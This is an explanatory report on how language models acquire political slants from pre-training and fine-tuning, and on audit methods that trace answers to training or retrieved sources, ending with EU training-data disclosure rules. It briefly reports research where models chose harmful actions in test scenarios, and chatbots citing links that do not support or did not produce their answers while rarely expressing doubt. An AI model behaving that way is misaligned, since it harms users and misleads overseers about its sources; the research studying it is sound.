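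Much of the apparent conflict between the three studies arises because they measured different attitudes. Ceron and colleagues asked about policies such as free childcare. OLMo 3's base model already took the same side on these policies as its fine-tuned versions. The correlation with the training text was 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data leaned the same way as the training text, so fine-tuning would not be expected to reverse the model's positions. This also makes it hard to say how much each contributed to the finished model.

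Bladon and Bent asked models which of two countries was in the right in an invented incident. Web text may well contain both sides of such disputes, and a base model trained on it could favour neither country consistently. Their scenarios leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, because the same story would make no sense with other countries' names in it. State media are likely to have their most distinctive line on those subjects.

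Waight and colleagues tested attitudes to a government, partly by comparing answers in different languages. Bladon and Bent's results help to check whether fine-tuning caused the gap between Chinese and English answers. The table shows how much the score for China rose or fell when the prompt changed from English to Chinese:

| Family | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.60 | +2.64 |
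| Llama 3 | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 | +0.81 | +0.25 |

Before any of the official fine-tuning, all seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese, as one would expect if the difference came from training text. However, most of the gaps were small, and the two largest came from the two least trustworthy base models. Claude wrote the translations, so their wording may also have contributed. Fine-tuning changed the gap a lot in some model families but in no consistent direction, and the average change was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.66).

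Training text and fine-tuning can both slant the same model. Fine-tuning made Llama 3's answers less favourable to China, but they remained more favourable in Chinese than in English. A company's fine-tuning can set how favourable a model's answers are overall, while the text available in each language affects how much the answers differ between languages.

"Not the data", in the title of Bladon and Bent's paper, is therefore a stronger claim than their experiment supports, because they never varied the pre-training data and because fine-tuning also uses data. Bladon and Bent do not know which part of fine-tuning caused the shifts, or whether any company intended them.

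### Changing the fine-tuning data, then the corpus

Experiments that keep the same base model and change only the fine-tuning data confirm that this stage can set political positions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points. Most of the WildChat shift came in the first tenth of training. Later training on preferences usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets take similar positions.

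Fine-tuning can also magnify an imbalance in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on answers to survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. They varied the Democratic share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On the questions covered in training, the models' answers leaned further than the data did. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of this excess, but not the lean itself. The small amount of political text in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leans left, so it could have a disproportionate effect. But most of that text isn't survey answers, so the size of the effect may differ.

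The base model still matters for other tendencies. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, gave two base models each other's fine-tuning data and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". The finished models' biases were closer to those of models with the same base than to those of models with the same fine-tuning data. The difference between "Freedom" and "Love" that Christian and colleagues traced to the base models was generally wider in larger models. Neither result is about party politics, and base models differ in design as well as in training text, so the text may not explain all of the effect.

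Isolating the effect of the training text requires pre-training the same model more than once on different text. Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did it in *Alignment Pretraining* to study a different question, whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varied only the text about AI, and gave every model the same fine-tuning.

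Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model chose the harmful one of two actions in 45% of test scenarios. A model trained on text that included about 1% invented documents in which AI systems behave well did so in 9%. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the other, so the effect of the text persisted. The invented documents closely matched the test scenarios, but a similar drop appeared on questions that had no matching documents.

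The same study also suggests that a base model's behavior can be a poor guide to how its training text will affect the fine-tuned model. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of harmful choices to 51% before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning that model behaved better than the ordinary one.

A decisive political test would copy this design. A developer would build two corpora that differ in only one respect, such as the amount of Chinese state media, pre-train a copy of the same model on each, and fine-tune both copies the same way. Repeating this with a second fine-tuning recipe would show the effect of fine-tuning. The developer would ask every model about countries, policies and governments, in English and Chinese, before and after fine-tuning. If training text drives the gap between English and Chinese answers, more state media should widen it under both recipes. If fine-tuning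 drives attitudes to countries, changing the recipe should change those answers whichever corpus the model was trained on.

Each of Tice and colleagues' pre-training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. Three runs on each of two corpora would take about 120,000 hours, and applying both fine-tuning recipes to each base model would add little computing time. A well-funded laboratory could do this, but models of that size are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Planted preferences faded in Graf and colleagues' larger models, which is a reason to repeat the test at full scale, though only a few companies could afford to.

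## Provenance audits that trace an answer to its sources

A provenance audit tries to trace an answer, or a tendency in answers, to the documents it came from. Pre-training the same model on two corpora can show that a kind of text causes a slant, but not where a particular false sentence came from. Some audit methods look in the training data, and others look in the pages that a search returned.

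### Searching the training text

The simplest method is to search the training corpus for a phrase from the answer. This requires an open corpus and a fast way to search it. The training data of OLMo 2's largest model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, so reading all of it for every phrase would take too long.

A search engine called infini-gram solves this with a sorted index. It lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, which puts all occurrences of "the lower house rejected" next to one another. The program then searches the list the way a person uses a dictionary: it looks in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about

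$$\log_2(4.6\times 10^{12})\approx 42$$

steps. The number of neighbouring entries that begin with the phrase is the number of times it occurs.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, extended this search to whole answers from the OLMo models. Their system takes a finished answer and works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, stays within one sentence and is not part of a longer match.
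2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard version of the word-matching methods that search engines use. The query here is the user's question plus the answer.

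The user sees the answer with the matching text highlighted and the documents beside it. The first three steps are the slow part and take about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. The search also covers the fine-tuning data, so it can show which stage's training data contained a phrase. For example, OLMo solved a math contest problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data.

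Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. A match may come from a fact-check that quotes a false claim to reject it.

Exact search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share. A translated or rewritten news report would probably cause the same problem. Waight and colleagues partly avoided it in their search for scripted news by accepting incomplete matches between documents.

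### Tracing a political tendency

Keyword search is looser than exact search and suits questions about a tendency. What's In My Big Data, a tool for analysing large corpora, can take a list of keywords and return the documents that contain them. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the text of five open corpora.

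For a case about lethal injection, the researchers searched the corpus for "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), and they used the average rating as the corpus's position. Each of eight models answered the question behind each case 30 times, and they used the share of its answers supporting the court as the model's position. An existing survey provided the views of at least 1,500 Americans on each case.

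The positions of two fine-tuned OLMo models correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with those expressed in Dolma, their training corpus. Both correlations were significantly stronger than the models' correlations with the views of the public, Democrats or Republicans. Xu and colleagues conclude that models reflect their training data more than public opinion.

With only 32 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the higher correlation runs from about 0.36 to 0.80. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o and Google's Gemma also correlated significantly with Dolma, although their training data is secret. A model's resemblance to a corpus therefore doesn't show that it learned its views there. The study by Ceron and colleagues has the same weakness, because its corpora were so alike. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with either of the corpora linked to it.

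Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's positions and its fine-tuning data. But their search found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one fine-tuning dataset and 10 in the other, so the missing correlation is weak evidence that fine-tuning had no effect.

Keyword search also finds documents that are on the same topic as the answer but may have little to do with it. For a case on handgun bans, one result was an article about Barack Obama's record on gun control. Llama's ratings of such documents agreed fairly well with a person's (a rank correlation of 0.68 on a small sample), but an accurate rating does not show that a document was the source of a model's opinion.

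### Completing a phrase from memory

When a company keeps its training data secret, an auditor can still use the completion test that Waight and colleagues applied to phrases from state media, and measure the share of distinctive passages that the model continues correctly. Their test allowed small differences from the original text, while *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gives the model the first 25 tokens of a passage and requires the next 25 to match exactly.

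That share means little without a comparison, because models sometimes complete text they have never seen. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of passages that a model completed word for word even though its training data did not contain them in that form. They include a list of December dates with their days of the week and a list of US presidents with their years in office. A model that has learned the pattern can continue it without having memorised that particular text. Stock political phrases can be almost as predictable, so the auditor should also test similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as ones published after its cutoff.

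A failed completion is ambiguous too. In *Train Once, Answer All*, many of the passages that a small OLMo model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate that is often repeated on the web. A model may learn a claim from a news report that appears only once or twice without memorising the report's exact wording. Fine-tuning can also make a chatbot refuse to continue a text. Completion tests are therefore better at showing that a model has seen a widely copied text than at tracing a particular fact.

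### Estimating a document's influence

To establish that a document caused an answer, an auditor would need to know whether the model would have answered differently without it. The direct test is to remove the document and train the model again, but nobody can do that for each of 3 billion documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

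$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(\theta,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta,z)$$

Here $z$ is a training document, $z'$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss $L$ is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The first and last factors are the gradients of the answer's loss and the document's loss, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect those losses. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, a table of how the gradients of the training loss change as the weights change. It adjusts for how removing a document would shift some weights more easily than others. A positive score means that removing the document should make the answer less likely.

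If a model had only one weight, the formula would be multiplication. With a gradient of 2 for the answer, a gradient of 3 for the document and a Hessian of 4, the score is $2\times\tfrac14\times3=1.5$. If the document's gradient were −3, the score would be −1.5, and removing the document should make the answer more likely. The auditor calculates a score for each document and ranks the documents by score.

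For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. GradSim leaves it out and compares gradients directly. TrackStar replaces it with a smaller table of how compressed gradients vary together. K-FAC approximates it layer by layer, using products of smaller tables. MAGIC instead works back through the whole training run, which should be more accurate but is hard to use for many answers.

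The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the loss, and developers rarely train large models that far. It also estimates the effect of removing only one document at a time. If a thousand sites carry the same false story, removing any one copy may not change the model's answer, although removing all of them would. This is a serious limitation for tracing propaganda campaigns, which rely on repetition.

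Sindlinger and colleagues tested the three approximations on small models, where they could check the results. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The first model correctly gave 261 facts that the second did not, so the removed text must have mattered for those facts.

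For each of these facts, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. Even with the best method, only 26% of the sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, or 35% for a model trained on another corpus. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The sentences an audit lists as sources may have influenced the model's answer. A model that has often read "Paris", for example, is more likely to give it as an answer to any question about capitals. But most of the listed sentences don't state the claim the auditor wants to trace.

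The retraining also produced good evidence that a matching sentence in the training data doesn't necessarily cause the model's answer. The first model's accuracy implies that it correctly answered questions on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covered well enough to test. Retraining without the matching sentences eliminated 261 of these, leaving about 400. Some matching sentences may have escaped the filter because they used other names, and some multiple-choice answers may have been lucky guesses. Even so, an exact search would have found matching sentences for all 660 facts, and the model's answers on more than half apparently didn't depend on them.

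Results on a larger model also suggest that finding text that states a fact is a different task from finding text that causes a model's answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights. TrackStar was better than earlier gradient-based methods at finding examples that affected the model's predictions, but a plain BM25 search was better at finding text that stated the fact. As models improved, the examples that affected predictions and the text that stated the fact became more alike.

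Few influence studies have dealt with political answers. *f-INE* (2025) added 50 slanted examples about each of several subjects, including Joe Biden, to a clean fine-tuning dataset. One example listed two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives and added that critics thought they might be "more about optics than effective change". Because the researchers had planted the slant, they knew which examples an influence estimate should find. That makes it a good test, but a fine-tuning dataset is far easier to search than a pre-training corpus. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) cites work in which animal-welfare advocates' edits to Wikipedia changed models' predictions, and concrete text about companies' commitments had more total influence than scorecards that rated them.

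The choice of method can also be political. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could pick whichever method supports their claim about whose data mattered. An auditor who blames a slant on one newspaper should also report the results of other methods.

### Checking a citation

Retrieved pages are easier to audit than training text because chatbots usually link to some of them, but the links have to work. The Tow Center tested whether chatbots could identify a news article from an excerpt, and CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the results in March 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight chatbots, 1,600 queries in all. They asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, and graded whether the article, publisher and address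 were right. For every excerpt, Google listed the original article among its first three results.

The chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited a link that led to an error page. Other links led to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong answers, because they declined fewer queries.

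The researchers ran each query only once, few users ask chatbots to identify an excerpt, and the tested products are now old. The test also doesn't show whether chatbots correctly report the sources of their own answers. The test is still a reason to open every link in an audit, because the linked page may not exist or may differ from the one the chatbot used.

The auditor next checks whether each linked page supports the sentence it accompanies. This involves splitting the answer into separate statements, opening the links and having a person or a model compare the two. The check gives two measures: the share of statements that their links support, and the share of links that support their statements. If an answer has five statements and four links, and three of the links each support a different statement, the scores are 60% and 75%. An answer with high scores can still be false, because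 the pages themselves may be wrong.

A link to a page doesn't show that the page produced the answer. A model may have the answer in its weights, write it down and then link to a retrieved page that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful. When a publisher corrects an article, an answer that came from the article should change, but one that came from the weights may stay the same and keep its link.

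To test whether a page mattered, the auditor can remove it and ask again. In the notation used earlier, where $x$ is everything in the prompt, the effect of page $d$ on answer $y$ is

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)-P_\theta(y\mid x\text{ without }d).$$

Chatbots vary their wording from one run to the next, so the auditor has to run each version many times and count how often the claim appears. Removing pages one at a time can also mislead. If two pages make the same claim, the chatbot can still draw it from one when the other is removed, so the auditor also needs to test removing both together.

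### One false answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether parliament passed the pension bill. The chatbot answers, "The lower house passed it. The bill raises the pension age to 67 and abolishes the minimum pension," and links to a newspaper's report of the vote. The last claim is false, since the bill raises the minimum pension. Last year's failed bill would have abolished it. The chatbot runs on an open model with a public corpus, so an auditor can examine every part of it.

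The auditor first saves the model version, the system prompt and the four pages that the search returned. They then ask the question 20 times with those pages and get the false claim 16 times, so the original error was not a one-off.

The next step is to rerun the question without search. The claim now appears in 5 of 20 runs. The model can therefore produce the claim from stored knowledge, but something in the retrieved pages makes it much more common.

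The auditor then reads the pages. The newspaper report covers the vote, but the extract in the prompt stops before the paragraph on the minimum pension. An undated page from a union attacks "the pension bill" for abolishing the minimum pension, and a blog has copied that page. The fourth page explains how parliament votes. Removing the newspaper report leaves the claim in 15 of 20 answers, a change that chance could easily explain, so the page that the chatbot cited did not cause the error. Removing only the union's page or only the blog also changes little. Removing both reduces the claim to 5 of 20 answers, the same rate as without search.

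To find out where those five answers came from, the auditor searches the corpus for "abolish the minimum pension" and several other wordings. The search returns 300 documents, nearly all of them accurate reports about last year's bill. The model could have learned the claim from these documents, but the search doesn't show that it did.

Finally, the auditor gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the unfinished sentence "The pension bill would" and compares the probabilities of "abolish the minimum pension" and "raise the minimum pension". Both models assign "abolish" a higher probability by about the same margin, so the difference existed before fine-tuning.

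The most likely explanation is that two copies of an old union page caused most of the false answers, while outdated knowledge from pre-training caused the rest. Nobody had to publish a falsehood for this to happen, because the union's page was accurate when it appeared. Adding the full newspaper report to the prompt would test a possible remedy. Other results would have pointed elsewhere:

| If the auditor had found this | It would have suggested this | But this could also explain it |
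|---|---|---|
| The claim never appeared without search | A retrieved page was necessary | The model declined to answer without search |
| The claim was just as common without search | Stored knowledge was enough | The pages could also have produced it on their own |
| Removing the cited page ended the error | The answer depended on that page | The page misled the model without stating the claim |
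| The corpus contained no match | The model combined or invented facts | The source used other words or another language |
| Only the fine-tuned model preferred "abolish" | Fine-tuning introduced the preference | The base model knew the claim but the test did not bring it out |

Researchers would have to retrain the model without the 300 documents to prove that they caused the remaining errors, as in the designs that separate training text from fine-tuning. Estimating influence takes less compute, but each document would probably get a low score because the other 299 contain the same claim.

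### What outsiders can't see

An outsider can do only part of this audit on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. The auditor can switch off search in some products, paste saved pages into a prompt to imitate retrieval, and run completion tests. But the companies don't publish their training corpora, and influence estimates require the model's weights. Outsiders also usually can't question the base model or see every page the software retrieved. An API that lists more pages only partly solves this, because its searches can differ from those in the app. The companies themselves could carry out nearly every step.

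EU law now requires some disclosure. Under the AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers both pre-training and fine-tuning:

- **Amount of text:** one of three ranges, of which the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.
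- **Public datasets:** the names of the large ones, and a general description of the others.
- **Text the company crawled:** the names of the crawlers, the dates of collection, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer.
- **Licensed data:** whether the company has licences and for what type of content, such as text or images, but not from whom.
- **Text written by AI:** the names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market.

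Companies don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works they used. They also don't have to report what a chatbot retrieves when it answers a question, unless the model learns from it. The notice acknowledges that retrieved text may significantly influence a model's output, but leaves its disclosure voluntary.

The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while older models have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries by January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's document scored 33%.

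More companies published summaries once fines became possible on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab describes compliance at that point and complains that even the published summaries were very hard to find. The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. It also covers all later releases of that model, so it may not help an auditor explain why two versions answer differently.

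Even a complete summary would not be enough for the pension audit. The list of crawled domains could show that a company had collected text from the union's site. It could include quite small sites, since the top 10% of a crawl covering 15 million domains would be 1.5 million names. But it would not show which pages the company used, how often a claim appeared in them or whether they supported it. A domain's absence would prove little, because other sites could have copied its text.

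The domain list also has a large gap. The template counts a Common Crawl release as a public dataset, so a company that uses one can name the dataset without listing its sites. An auditor could search the release but would not know which pages the company's filters had kept. For text outside the list, the Commission only recommends that companies tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain.

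A company could reveal much more without publishing its corpus. To help with errors from training text, it could let approved auditors search for a phrase and see the number of matching documents, their dates and a few short extracts, as OLMoTrace does for an open model. It could also keep a record of the pages behind each answer and give it to the user on request, which would help with errors from search. Neither measure would replace the tests that remove a document and measure what changes.
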